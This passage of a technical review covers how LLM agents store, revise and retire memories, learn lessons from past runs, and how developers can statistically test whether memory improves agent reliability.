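CUPMem almost removed the difference between same-fact and spreading changes on direct questions, which suggests that searching the affected areas works. It helped much less with practical requests, where it scored 32% and 43%, well below Gemini 3.1 Pro without any framework (71% and 55%). An assistant can reject a false assumption just by knowing that the old entry no longer holds, but to plan a trip to the office it must also use the new facts, even when the question gives no sign that they matter.

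These results come from the benchmark's own developers. They fixed CUPMem's list of areas before the evaluation and didn't take it from the list used to generate the scenarios, but both lists cover similar parts of everyday life, including health, location, routine and work. A user whose important facts fall outside those areas might benefit less. CUPMem also costs about $0.37 per scenario, compared with $0.02 for LightMem.

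An outside test supports the main result. In *TRACE*, Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran CUPMem with a newer model, Qwen3.5-122B, on 60 of STALE's spreading changes. It scored 80.6% overall and 75.0% on practical requests, which suggests that the small model accounted for part of the earlier weakness. The researchers had no incentive to favor CUPMem, since it beat their own method, TRACE, which scored 58.9%. However, they changed the setting so that an agent leaves a team and returns after its teammates have changed the shared information. CUPMem used about two million tokens per episode, four times as many as TRACE and nine times as many as the methods that used the fewest.

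The changed setting also makes it hard to tell how much newer models have improved on STALE itself. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 46% on spreading changes in the original test. Xiong and colleagues' simplest baseline scored 70.3% on them with Gemini 3 Flash and 22.1% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and TRACE raised these scores to 88.8% and 54.4%. Published scores don't yet cover the flagship models of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

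### Linking each memory to those that rest on it

CUPMem uses common sense to guess which entries a change might affect. A framework could instead record those connections when it stores the entries. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, describe a system with links of two kinds, one from a memory to a claim that it supports and one from a claim to a decision that used it. In their example, the agent learns that Hotel X is sold out on January 10, and PACMI proceeds as follows:

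1. A model compares the new evidence with the stored memories and finds the one that it directly replaces. The software marks that memory as superseded.
2. The software follows the links from it. A claim that the memory supported becomes "needs verification", and a decision that used the claim becomes "historical only". Everything else stays active, including memories that merely resemble the old one.
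3. When a question arrives, the software adjusts the search scores. For a question about the present, it adds 0.12 for an active entry and 0.04 for one that needs verification, and subtracts 0.10 for a historical entry and 0.22 for a superseded one. A question about the past reverses the preference.
4. A model checks whether the question assumes something that PACMI has marked as superseded. If so, the software adds the old and the current fact to the prompt, so that the answer can correct the mistake.

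Wang and colleagues compare PACMI with truth maintenance systems from the 1970s, which recorded the reasons for each conclusion so that a program could withdraw it when a reason no longer held.

The researchers tested PACMI on 100 cases, each with six old memories, one piece of new evidence and three questions. The versions of CUPMem and A-MEM in the table are simplified imitations that the researchers built themselves.

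| Method | Question about the present | Question that assumes the old state | Question about the past | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity search | 95% | 28% | 100% | 74% |
| Model rewrites the old memories | 100% | 47% | 42% | 63% |
| CUPMem-style | 97% | 43% | 100% | 80% |
| A-MEM-style | 100% | 71% | 100% | 90% |
| PACMI | 100% | 97% | 100% | 99% |

Almost all of PACMI's advantage comes from questions that assume the old state, and the check in step 4 seems to be the main reason. Without the check, errors on these 100 questions rose from 3 to 50. When Wang and colleagues instead removed the spread along links, errors on all 300 questions rose from 3 to 11, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.057). There is therefore little evidence yet that the links improve answers.

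The test may have been too small for the links to matter. The store held only six old memories and the prompt had room for five entries, so the answering model received the new evidence 98.7% of the time whether or not the software had marked the dependent entries. With thousands of memories in the store, the model would often miss that evidence. The test also favored PACMI because Wang and colleagues supplied the correct links. A real agent would have to infer them from conversation, and nobody has measured how well PACMI works when some links are missing or wrong. The file-based agent in MEME did write notes about such links itself, but only with an expensive model, and it reached 32% on Cascade.

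### The cost of retiring too much

An agent that retires memories freely will rarely act on an outdated one, but it will lose information that the user still needs. Rewriting entries in place does the clearest damage. In the PACMI test, a method that had a model rewrite old memories answered only 42% of the questions about the past, because it had erased the earlier values. When Wang and colleagues stopped PACMI from preserving history, its score on these questions fell from 100% to 36%.

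Retiring too much can also go unnoticed if a developer measures only the agent's answers. In one of Xiong and colleagues' tests, an agent returned to its team with saved memories that were still valid in half the cases and outdated in the other half. A policy that emptied the memory on every return answered 96.4% of the questions correctly with the Qwen model. It rejected all the outdated information but also discarded all the valid information, which these questions rarely needed. TRACE answered 94.3% correctly while keeping 96.0% of the valid information and rejecting 98.8% of the outdated information.

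Keeping every memory can hurt an agent's performance. *TEPA* (2026), which describes a system that revokes outdated memories, reports that when an environment reversed completely, an agent without revocation did worse than one with no memory.

STALE and the PACMI test can't show whether a system retires too many memories. Every scenario in STALE contains a real change, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that every linked memory in their cases is affected. PACMI marks a decision as historical if it used a doubtful claim, even if there were other good reasons for the decision. A fairer test would add events that sound important but leave the stored memory true. If the user breaks a finger, for instance, the assistant should still remember that they take the train to work.

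Retiring a memory can also change the wrong entry or have no effect. *StaleBench* (2026) reports that a method called ERASE, when run on a smaller model, sometimes edited a neighbouring fact along with the outdated one. Graphiti marks outdated facts as invalid when it writes to the store, but its default search does not use the marks. A developer who relies on such marks should check that they change what the search returns.

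In ordinary conversations, a framework may rarely need to change stored memories, and it can make mistakes when it does. Bao and colleagues found that updates and deletions made up only 4.4% of Mem0's decisions on LOCOMO, and fewer than half of those changed the store. When they stopped Mem0 from updating or deleting anything, its accuracy rose from 67.4% to 69.4%. This result suggests limiting updates to cases where a change has clear consequences. It doesn't show that an assistant can do without them, because LOCOMO mostly asks about facts that don't change.

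Many changes are also temporary. A broken leg usually heals in a few months, after which the entry about cycling may be true again. STALE avoids this problem by dating each question to a time when the new state still applies, and Xiong and colleagues leave restoring retired memories to future work. For now, an assistant could keep the cycling entry, mark the current commute as unknown, and, the next time it needs to plan the trip, ask the user how they are getting to work.

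## Reusing lessons from the agent's own past runs

An agent can remember both what a user has told it and how its own tasks went. A coding agent that has spent an hour working out how to run a project's tests shouldn't have to work it out again next week. But the model infers such lessons from a run instead of being told them by a user, so they may be wrong from the start.

### Turning a run into an example or a lesson

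The simplest method is to save the whole trajectory and show it to the agent when a similar task comes up. But trajectories are long and contain many details that matter only once, so some systems have a model condense them into lessons.

Reflexion keeps an agent's notes for further attempts at the same task. When Shinn and colleagues tested it on the household game AlfWorld, their software ended an attempt if the agent took more than 30 actions or kept repeating an action that got the same response. The agent then wrote down what had gone wrong and started again with its last three notes in the prompt. It solved 130 of the 134 tasks over 12 rounds of attempts. Without the notes, a common failure was that the agent acted as if it were holding an object it had never picked up.

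Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *ExpeL*, extended this idea to lessons that apply across tasks:

1. The agent attempts a set of training tasks and uses Reflexion to retry the ones it fails.
2. A model compares a failed and a successful attempt at the same task, or looks for patterns in successful attempts at several tasks. It then adds a rule to a list, rewrites a rule, or votes one up or down.
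3. Each rule starts with a score of two. Upvotes and rewrites raise the score, downvotes lower it, and the software deletes the rule if it reaches zero.
4. On a new task, the agent receives the whole list and the most similar successful trajectories.

Zhao and colleagues included the votes because even a successful run can contain poor actions and lead to a misleading rule.

*Agent Workflow Memory* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) extracts procedures, called workflows, from runs that a model has judged successful. The model replaces particular values with general names, so a search for dry cat food becomes a search for "{product-name}". Later workflows can build on earlier ones. On a map website, for example, the agent learned to find a place by name, then used those steps in a workflow for finding a place's zip code.

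With GPT-4 on WebArena, a test of 812 tasks on five websites, the agent with workflows solved 35.5% of tasks. A similar agent that read the pages in the same form but had no workflows solved 15.0%. Many WebArena tasks share a template, which makes a stored procedure unusually useful. When the test included only one task from each template, the scores were 33.2% with workflows and 20.5% without.

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) also learns from failures. A model labels each run a success or a failure without seeing the correct answer, then writes several lessons, each with a title, a one-sentence description and an explanation. The lessons describe strategies from successful runs and mistakes to avoid from failed ones. On WebArena, they raised the success rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 40.5% to 48.8% and of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 41.7% to 46.3%. On SWE-bench Verified, a set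 of real software problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 54.0% to 57.4%.

Failed runs are useful only if the system treats them as failures. On WebArena's shopping tasks, adding failed runs raised ReasoningBank's score from 46.5% to 49.7% but lowered Agent Workflow Memory's from 44.4% to 42.2%. Agent Workflow Memory probably did worse because it turns runs into procedures to follow, and the procedures it gets from failed runs are poor.

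### What a success label leaves out

A run might contain 20 actions but end with a single label, success or failure. The label doesn't show which actions caused the outcome, which were harmless and which made the task harder. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. A model that writes a lesson from the run has to guess which actions mattered.

*Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from AlfWorld, where some tasks require the agent to look at an object under a desk lamp. In one successful run, the lamp was on from turn 4 with a pencil on the desk beside it, but the game didn't end until the agent picked up the pencil on turn 8. The agent therefore has to hold the object while the lamp is on.

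ExpeL analyzed this run together with several other successful ones and reached a different conclusion. Its rule was that turning on the lamp finishes the task as long as the object is beside the lamp, even if the agent isn't holding the object. Later, the agent had to look at a vase under a lamp. It turned on the lamp, saw the vase on the desk beside it, declared the task finished and failed. Without memory, the same agent had solved this task in all three of its runs.

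The label was correct, since the pencil run did succeed. The run also contained the evidence against the rule, between turns 4 and 8, but the agent received only the rule.

Comparing a failed and a successful attempt at the same task can narrow down the cause of the failure, although the two attempts usually differ in more than one action. ExpeL normally makes such comparisons, but Lee and colleagues gave it only one run per task, so their experiment probably understates what it can do.

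### Copied examples and spreading errors

Storing the whole run avoids guessing at a lesson, but the agent may copy the run's mistakes. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied this in three agents that used GPT-4o-mini. One wrote code to answer questions about health records, one predicted a path for a self-driving car, and one identified attacks on a network. For each new task, the agent retrieved one to four similar past cases, each with the output it had produced.

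The more closely a retrieved case resembled the new task, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output. This helps when the stored output is right, but otherwise the agent tends to repeat the error, and storing the new run adds another bad example to the memory used for later tasks.

Xiong and colleagues started each agent with 100 or 180 stored cases and compared four policies for adding more:

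| What the agent added to memory | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every run | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Runs that a model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Runs that passed a strict check | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Storing every run made the health-records agent less accurate than storing nothing new. Its accuracy was 13.0%, so about 2,000 of the roughly 2,400 cases in its memory must have been wrong. Storing only checked runs more than doubled its accuracy.

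The strict check represents a careful human reviewer, but Xiong and colleagues simulated it by comparing each output with the correct answer. An agent in ordinary use rarely has that answer, so 38.9% is what a nearly perfect check could achieve. The model's own check, which is more realistic, helped greatly with health records, but the driving agent scored lower with it than with nothing added to its memory.

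To test whether stored errors were responsible, the researchers let the driving agent retrieve the same cases but replaced the stored outputs with correct ones. At first, the agent did better with the correct outputs, whichever runs it stored. When it stored every run, or every run that a model approved, this advantage grew over time, which is good evidence that the errors accumulated. When it stored only runs that passed the strict check, the advantage gradually disappeared, and after about 2,000 tasks the agent did better with its own outputs than with the correct ones.

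ReasoningBank seems less sensitive to mistaken labels. Its judge was right 72.7% of the time on the shopping tasks, and the agent's success rate changed little when Ouyang and colleagues simulated judges that were 70% to 90% accurate. A mislabelled run can still yield a true observation about how a website works, whereas a wrong output is of little use as an example. The two studies also used different models and tasks, so the form of the memory may not explain the whole difference.

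### When a deleted rule comes back

Deleting a faulty lesson may not remove its influence. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe a process they call error reproduction. Suppose a shopping agent has stored a needless rule to empty the basket before every search:

1. The agent follows the rule, and the framework saves the resulting runs.
2. Someone notices the rule and deletes it.
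3. A model looks for lessons in the saved runs, finds that the agent emptied the basket in all of them, and writes the rule again.

The evidence that this happens in practice is only suggestive. The researchers recorded which stored rules were in the prompt during each run and flagged a rule if tasks that retrieved it had a success rate at least five percentage points lower than other tasks. In most of the six settings, new rules derived from runs with a flagged rule in the prompt were more likely to be flagged themselves, by up to 55 percentage points. But a rule that the agent retrieves mainly for hard tasks will look harmful even if it is sound, and so will later rules for the same tasks. The researchers also don't report how many rules were in each group.

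Their alternative, Anti-Persistence, keeps the runs and their outcomes but never stores a lesson. For each task, it works as follows:

1. The software looks up how different kinds of guidance worked on similar earlier tasks and chooses one. It can show the agent past runs directly, or have a model write an action pattern, a plan or a list of mistakes to avoid.
2. It retrieves up to five suitable past runs, and the model writes the guidance if necessary.
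3. The agent attempts the task with this guidance.
4. The software saves the run and its outcome, then discards the guidance.

Wang, Panaganti and Zhou compared this method with storing runs, lessons or both. The agents practised in ten rounds of 50 tasks, then attempted new tasks without changing their memories. ScienceWorld is a text game like AlfWorld, and WebShop is a simulated online shop. The table shows success rates in percent.

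| Model and test | No memory | Runs | Lessons | Both | Temporary guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, AlfWorld | 29.3 | 41.6 | 42.7 | 33.3 | 54.7 |
| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 33.3 | 45.3 | 37.3 | 35.3 | 46.3 |
| Llama-4-Scout, ScienceWorld | 9.4 | 20.0 | 18.9 | 7.2 | 30.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, AlfWorld | 70.4 | 84.4 | 84.7 | 81.9 | 96.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 36.0 | 50.7 | 38.3 | 47.0 | 54.0 |
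| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ScienceWorld | 27.2 | 43.8 | 34.0 | 36.3 | 52.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B, AlfWorld | 72.7 | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.3 | 97.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B, WebShop | 43.3 | 48.0 | 45.3 | 51.3 | 53.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B, ScienceWorld | 44.2 | 51.7 | 46.7 | 56.3 | 54.1 |
| Average | 40.6 | 53.5 | 49.0 | 49.3 | 59.9 |

Memory usually helped, despite the paper's title. The three kinds of stored memory beat no memory in 26 of 27 comparisons, and stored runs raised Gemma-4-31B's score on AlfWorld from 72.7% to 96.0%. Adding lessons to stored runs lowered the score in seven of the nine settings, but the combination still beat no memory in every setting except Llama-4-Scout on ScienceWorld.

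The same method can also have opposite effects on different models. In these tests, ExpeL raised Qwen3-Coder-Next's score on AlfWorld from 70.4% to 88.0% but lowered Llama-4-Scout's from 29.3% to 7.2%.

Temporary guidance had the best average score, and in eight settings it beat stored runs, stored lessons and the two combined. Part of its advantage may come from choosing the kind of guidance for each task, which the other designs don't do. A more direct test used the same guidance for the current task and varied only whether the software kept it afterwards. Discarding it was better in all four settings, by 28.0 points for Llama-4-Scout on AlfWorld but only 3.3 for Qwen3-Coder-Next on the same game.

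### Gain, regression and chance

Lee and colleagues measured gain and regression over repeated runs. They ran the agent on each task three times without memory, counting the task as solved if at least two runs succeeded, and then three times with memory. Gain was the agent's success rate with memory on the previously unsolved tasks, and regression was its failure rate with memory on the previously solved ones.

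PlanCraft, a test of crafting items in Minecraft, shows why both figures matter. With ExpeL, the agent solved an average of 16 tasks it had failed without memory, but failed 16 it had solved without it. The overall score barely changed, although 32 of the 200 outcomes were different.

Some of these changes would have happened anyway, because an agent's results vary between runs even with the same memory. If an agent had a 90% chance of solving any task on each run, it would fail about 10% of its previously solved tasks when run again with nothing changed. Lee and colleagues measured this effect by running the agent three more times without memory, and found an average regression of 9.7% across their eight test sets.

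A regression rate therefore means little until a developer compares it with the rate from a plain rerun. With WikiTrace, a system that links each lesson to the run it came from, the agent failed on 4.5% of the tasks it had already solved. That was less than half the rate of a rerun with no memory, so the lessons made its successes more repeatable. With the same lessons but no links, the regression rate was 6.5%. The three earlier methods regressed about as often as a plain rerun or more often.

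To find out how memory causes failures, Lee and colleagues collected 355 runs in which an agent with memory failed a task that it had solved in all three runs without memory. A judge model, GPT-5.6 Sol, compared each failed run with a successful one, found the first turn where they diverged, and chose a cause for the failure. The table also gives each method's average score on the eight test sets, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the agent's model. The average without memory was 79.5.

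| Method | Average score | Failures | Lesson was wrong | Lesson didn't fit the task | Agent misused the lesson | Agent ignored a better lesson | No link to memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExpeL | 80.3 | 101 | 31 | 5 | 11 | 2 | 52 |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 81.6 | 68 | 2 | 11 | 13 | 6 | 36 |
| ReasoningBank | 81.7 | 78 | 15 | 8 | 13 | 1 | 41 |
| Lessons without links | 87.0 | 62 | 15 | 11 | 2 | 10 | 24 |
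| WikiTrace | 90.2 | 46 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 9 | 18 |
| All | | 355 | 70 | 41 | 45 | 28 | 171 |

The judge traced 184 of the failures, or 52%, to something in memory. It found no such link in the other 171, many of which may be chance failures like those that occur when a task is rerun. The split is approximate because the judge relied largely on the agent's written reasoning, and a memory can influence an agent without appearing there.

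Wrong lessons were the most common memory-related cause of failure, accounting for 31 of ExpeL's 101 failures but only 2 of Agent Workflow Memory's 68. A workflow lists steps that the agent took in a successful run. An ExpeL rule is a broader claim about the environment, which can be false even if every run it was drawn from succeeded.

A true lesson can also cause a failure when it doesn't fit the task. In AppWorld, which simulates everyday phone apps, a contact texted to ask for an Amazon order and a payment request. ReasoningBank had stored a lesson about replying by text when a contact asks for information. The agent completed both jobs, then cited the lesson and texted the contact an unrequested confirmation. The run failed the test because the agent had changed the phone's message records. Many people would have welcomed the message, so this failure is less serious than the one with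 the lamp.

### Checking entries before storing them and deleting them later

The results from Xiong and colleagues strongly support checking runs before storing them, if the check is accurate. This works well in programming, because automatic tests can often show whether the code works. Without such tests, a developer has to rely on a model's judgment or ask people to review a sample.

Checking the outcome doesn't establish that a lesson is true, as the lamp rule shows. A system can also have a model assess each lesson. In a small trial by Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, GPT-5.5 reviewed new lessons before the agent stored them, and success on WebShop rose from 38.7% to 46.0%.

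Another way to remove bad entries is to record how well the agent does when it uses them. Xiong and colleagues deleted a stored run once the agent had retrieved it more than a set number of times and the average result on those tasks was too low. With the strict check, deleting runs this way raised the health-records agent's accuracy from 38.9% to 42.7% and the network agent's from 63.3% to 67.7%. With the model's less accurate check, it lowered the network agent's score from 60.7% to 53.1%, since an inaccurate check can let bad runs into memory and later cause good ones to be deleted.

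Deletion can save space with little loss of accuracy. When Xiong and colleagues also removed runs that the agent rarely retrieved, the health-records memory shrank from 1,012 cases to 248, and accuracy was 42.9%.

The evidence on deletion is weaker for stored lessons. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou's implementation of AutoRefine removes the least useful fifth of the frequently used lessons every two rounds. It scored higher than a plain store of lessons in two of their nine settings, the same in one and lower in six. It also writes and retrieves lessons differently from the plain store, so deletion may not explain these results.

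A usefulness score also needs to reflect how much evidence supports it. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Memory as Belief*, point out that a simple success rate ranks a lesson that worked once in one use above one that worked 97 times in 100. A common correction is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure:

estimated usefulness = (successes + 1) / (uses + 2)

This gives 0.67 for the lesson with one success and 0.96 for the lesson with 97 successes. The researchers' system, BEAM, goes further by training a small model to estimate how useful a lesson is for the task at hand. For example, a lesson may recommend searching a structure by recursion, which may work on small programming problems but exceed the memory limits on large ones.

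When an agent uses several lessons at once, its success doesn't show which of them helped. BEAM repeats the task with one lesson removed at a time. If the agent succeeds with all five lessons but fails without the third, BEAM credits the third. Testing five lessons this way takes five extra runs per task, and any single comparison can mislead. Lee and colleagues found that almost one in ten solved tasks failed when rerun with nothing changed.

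### Keeping the run behind each lesson

WikiTrace lets the agent check lessons when it needs them, instead of trying to remove every bad lesson in advance. For each past run, a model writes up to three lessons and a summary of why the run succeeded or failed. Each lesson links to the summary and to the complete trajectory. The agent receives every lesson at the start of a task. It is instructed to open a lesson's source if the lesson lacks a necessary detail, conflicts with another lesson or came from a failed run, and whenever an action fails.

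In one PlanCraft task, a lesson from a failed run wrongly ruled out a method that another lesson recommended. With WikiTrace, the agent followed a link to the successful run, saw that the method had worked, and completed the task. When it had the same lessons without links, it followed the wrong one and failed.

In the three text games, the agent opened sources in 22% of runs on easy tasks and 44% of runs on hard ones. When it did, what it read changed its plan 43% of the time. WikiTrace's advantage over the version without links was largest, at 17.3 points, when an action had failed and the agent searched past runs for a specific fact.

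Links are particularly useful for lessons from failures, which depend on a guess about what went wrong. When Lee and colleagues built the memory only from failed runs, links reduced the regression rate from 9.3% to 7.1% on PlanCraft and from 9.4% to 8.9% on ScienceWorld. Failed runs are still worth keeping, because lessons from them led to higher scores than lessons from successful runs, and using both led to the highest scores.

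WikiTrace added 10.7 points to the average score, but only 3.2 of them came from the links and the instructions to use them. The other 7.5 came from the lessons themselves. Even when the agent never opened a source, it did better than the version without links and reported using fewer lessons. The instructions may have made it more selective. With links, the cost was only 1.17 times that of the same lessons without them.

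The design also limits how many lessons the agent can use, because it reads all of them at the start. That is practical with lessons from about 50 runs, but an agent with thousands of lessons would have to search for the relevant ones and could miss them.

### Whether to store lessons at all

Lee and colleagues found that stored lessons helped a great deal, even without links to their sources, but Wang, Panaganti and Zhou found that agents did better when they discarded lessons after use. In the WebShop trial, adding a permanent store of lessons lowered Anti-Persistence's score from 56.0% to 44.0%, even though GPT-5.5 had approved the lessons.

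The way each team built its memories may explain much of this disagreement. Lee and colleagues built each memory once, from runs in which the agent had no memory, so a faulty lesson could not affect the runs that later lessons came from. In the experiments by Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, the agent learned in ten rounds from runs that its earlier lessons had influenced. The models and the quality of the lessons also differed. In a test on 30 AppWorld tasks, Qwen3-Coder-Next succeeded on 23% with no lessons, 40% with correct lessons that GPT-5.5 had written in advance, and 20% with incorrect ones. Good lessons can therefore help a lot, and an agent that discards all of them has to work them out again.

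Both teams kept the original runs. There is little reason to delete them, because text takes up little space and nobody can check a lesson or write a better one without the run it came from. For a stable task with a reliable test of success, such as building a software project, a developer can reasonably store lessons with links to the runs that support them. Temporary guidance is safer when the agent learns continuously and has only its own judgment of what worked.

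A developer could also record which lessons were in the prompt during each run, and write new ones only from runs without doubtful lessons. In their mathematical analysis, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou note that excluding the other runs would prevent known faulty rules from returning through new lessons, although they didn't test this. The agent would learn nothing from the excluded runs, and an unflagged faulty rule could still lead to new lessons with the same error.

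## Testing whether the agent is reliable

A developer has to test their own agent to find out whether memory makes it more reliable, because nearly all the results above come from different tasks, models and memories. Comparing two average scores isn't enough, because an agent's results vary from run to run and its memory changes with use.

### A test in six steps

1. Run the agent without memory on a sample of real tasks, at least three times each. These runs show how much the results vary when nothing has changed.
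2. Add memory and keep the model version, prompt, tools and time limits the same. A developer who is also deciding whether to use written reasoning needs to run all four combinations of reasoning and memory.
3. For tasks that depend on a stored fact, write down in advance which fact the agent needs. Then check whether the store contains it, whether the search returned it, and whether the agent acts differently when the entry changes.
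4. Plant bad entries on purpose, such as a rule without its condition, an old address beside the new one, and a false statement that nothing else contradicts. In a matching set of runs, replace each bad entry with an irrelevant one of the same length, so that length can't explain the difference.
5. Repeat all of these runs. If the agent writes to its memory as it works, restore the same saved copy of the store before each run, or an error in one run can affect the next.
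6. Test again after weeks of use, with the same tasks and the memory that has built up by then.

Building the memory more than once also helps. Lee and colleagues built a new memory of past runs for each of their three trials. On one set of PlanCraft tasks, the standard deviation of the score across trials was 1.2 points without memory and 8.5 points with WikiTrace. Some of the extra variation probably came from differences between the memories, which repeated runs with a single memory would not reveal.

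The developer should save the stored entries, search results, model calls, grades and settings from every run. *Qwen-Planner-Agent* (2026) describes a test pipeline that keeps these records and counts timeouts and search-service errors separately from the model's mistakes. If 10 of 200 runs time out and the agent succeeds in 152 of the other 190, it succeeds in 80% of completed runs but only 76% of all runs. The 80% figure describes the agent's ability, and the 76% figure is closer to what a user would experience.

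### Is a small improvement real?

Suppose an agent solves 160 of 200 tasks without memory and 166 with it.

| | Solved with memory | Failed with memory | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved without memory | 146 | 14 | 160 |
| Failed without memory | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 166 | 34 | 200 |

The gain is 20 of 40, or 50%, and the regression is 14 of 160, or 8.75%. The average score rose by three percentage points, but this could easily be due to chance. An exact McNemar test, which Poikarayil and colleagues also used for their paired comparisons, uses only the 34 tasks whose outcome changed. If memory had no effect, each would be equally likely to change in either direction. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 20 to 14 would then be about 0.39, so the test doesn't establish an improvement. A split of 24 to 10 would have given a p-value of about 0.02.

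If memory makes the agent succeed on 10% of tasks it would otherwise fail and fail on 7% it would otherwise complete, with both percentages measured over all tasks, a developer would need about 1,500 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance threshold. The test assumes that the tasks are independent. Tasks that share a template or depend on the same stored entry tend to succeed or fail together, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent tasks.

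The 14 lost tasks don't show that memory did harm either. At the 9.7% rate that Lee and colleagues measured for plain reruns, the agent would lose 15 or 16 of the 160 tasks even without memory.

A rerun without memory also solves some tasks that failed the first time, so its gain should be subtracted from the gain with memory. Lee and colleagues found that WikiTrace's gain exceeded a rerun's by 35 percentage points, while the gains from three earlier memory methods exceeded it by only 7 to 14. In the 200-task example, if a rerun without memory solved 12 of the 40 failed tasks, about eight of the 20 tasks gained with memory could be attributed to memory.

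### Succeeding every time

An agent that succeeds 90% of the time may still be too unreliable for a job it has to do every day. If each run is independent, the chance of eight successes in a row is:

0.9^8 ≈ 0.43

τ-bench, a 2024 test of customer-service agents, introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on the same task in all of k runs, averaged over tasks. It is easily confused with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. As k grows, pass@k rises and pass^k falls. Pass@k suits a programmer who can test several attempts and keep one that works, but pass^k is a better fit for an assistant that books travel or changes a customer's order, because every attempt needs to succeed.

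To estimate pass^k, the developer runs each task n times, where n is at least k, and counts the successes c. The estimate for one task is:

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from the c successful ones, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k from all n runs. If a task succeeds in nine of ten runs, its estimated pass^2 is 36/45, or 80%. The developer then averages the estimates over all tasks.

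Average accuracy doesn't determine pass^k. An agent with 90% average accuracy has a pass^8 of 90% if it always solves the same 90% of tasks, but about 43% if every run has an independent 90% chance of success. A correct memory entry may help the agent reliably solve a task it used to solve only occasionally, and a bad entry may make it fail the same task every time. Because all the runs read the same store, their results may not be independent, so the developer should measure pass^k directly instead of calculating it from the average.

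### How memory ages

These tests measure an agent at a single point in time. In *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026) measured how agents change as their memories accumulate. The study appeared in May 2026, and a revised version adds experiments.

In the revised version, the researchers simulated 50 sessions with an imaginary user, about 122,000 tokens in all. The user stated facts about themselves in the first eight sessions, and later sessions added similar facts about other people, such as a cousin's library membership number. The researchers asked the same questions at ten points between sessions 8 and 50 and graded the answers by fixed rules. The table shows accuracy at sessions 8 and 50 on facts that never changed.

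| Memory | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-6-luna | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history in the context window | 93% → 8% | 100% → 94% | 97% → 97% |
| Plain search of the original text | 95% → 58% | 99% → 62% | 98% → 69% |
| Notes that the model manages itself | 48% → 19% | 90% → 87% | 97% → 92% |
| Latest session plus a summary of older ones | 52% → 7% | 49% → 2% | 91% → 8% |

With Claude Haiku 5.5, all four designs scored at least 91% at session 8, so a test at that point would have shown little difference between them. By session 50, one scored 97% and another 8%.

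Zhu and colleagues separate four causes of decline:

- In compression, the agent loses details when it shortens or rewrites its memory.
- In interference, the fact is still in the store, but similar entries keep the reader from finding or choosing it.
- In revision, a fact changes and the agent gives an old value.
- In maintenance, a change made to the system, such as replacing its model, causes it to lose stored facts.

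The next table shows each kind of loss at session 50 with GPT-6-luna. For maintenance, GPT-4o-mini took over writing to the memory at session 30.

| Memory | Facts missing from the store | Drop in accuracy on facts still stored | Changed facts answered with another version | Extra facts lost after the model change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain search | 0% | 37 points | 54% | 0 points |
| Mem0 | 8% | 18 points | 35% | 1 point |
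| SimpleMem | 0% | 11 points | 9% | 0 points |
| Self-managed notes | 9% | 3 points | 6% | 18 points |
| Latest session plus summary | 97% | 17 points | 4% | −1 point |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that no design is best in every respect, though SimpleMem came fairly close with this model. Individual histories vary widely around the averages. The extra loss for self-managed notes, for example, has a standard deviation of 25 points.

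An agent can lose facts when it compresses its memory. In session 4, a user said once that they were loyal to the skincare brand VelvetEssence. In one system, a model rewrote the whole memory after every session as a summary with a word limit. By session 30, the line about the brand had moved from 40% to 93% of the way through the text. The summary then exceeded its limit, and the software cut off the end, including that line. Another system used GPT-4o-mini to manage a notebook, and in one update the model deleted 86 notes and left five. When the researchers later asked for the user's favourite cosmetics brand, the model named a friend's favourite instead.

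Users may not notice this decline. With plain search, GPT-4o-mini rarely answered "I don't know" and increasingly gave someone else's value. Developers therefore can't rely on complaints or counts of "I don't know" to detect the problem, so the agent needs regular testing on questions with known answers.

### Finding the stage that failed

To locate a fault, Zhu and colleagues asked each question under three conditions:

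1. The agent uses its own memory as usual.
2. The software gives the reader all the relevant entries from the agent's store, so retrieval can't fail.
3. The software gives the reader the relevant messages from the original conversation, so neither writing nor retrieval can fail.

In conditions 2 and 3, the reader also receives competing facts and has to tell them apart. The differences in accuracy point to the stage at fault:

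retrieval error = accuracy in condition 2 − accuracy in condition 1

writing error = accuracy in condition 3 − accuracy in condition 2

use error = 1 − accuracy in condition 3

If an agent scores 60%, 75% and 95% under the three conditions, it loses 15 points when retrieving memories, 20 when writing them and 5 when using them. Improving how it writes memories would then be the most promising fix.

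Systems that give the same wrong answer can need different repairs. In one message history, the user's budget app, PennyTrack, worked with ZephyrBank, while a friend's app, CoinWatch, worked with StarlingBank. Asked which bank the user's app worked with, six of seven systems answered StarlingBank. Three of the six, including plain search and LightMem, answered correctly once they received all the relevant entries from their own stores. The other three needed the original messages. Mem0, for instance, had stored "It integrates with a banking service known as StarlingBank" without recording what "it" referred to.

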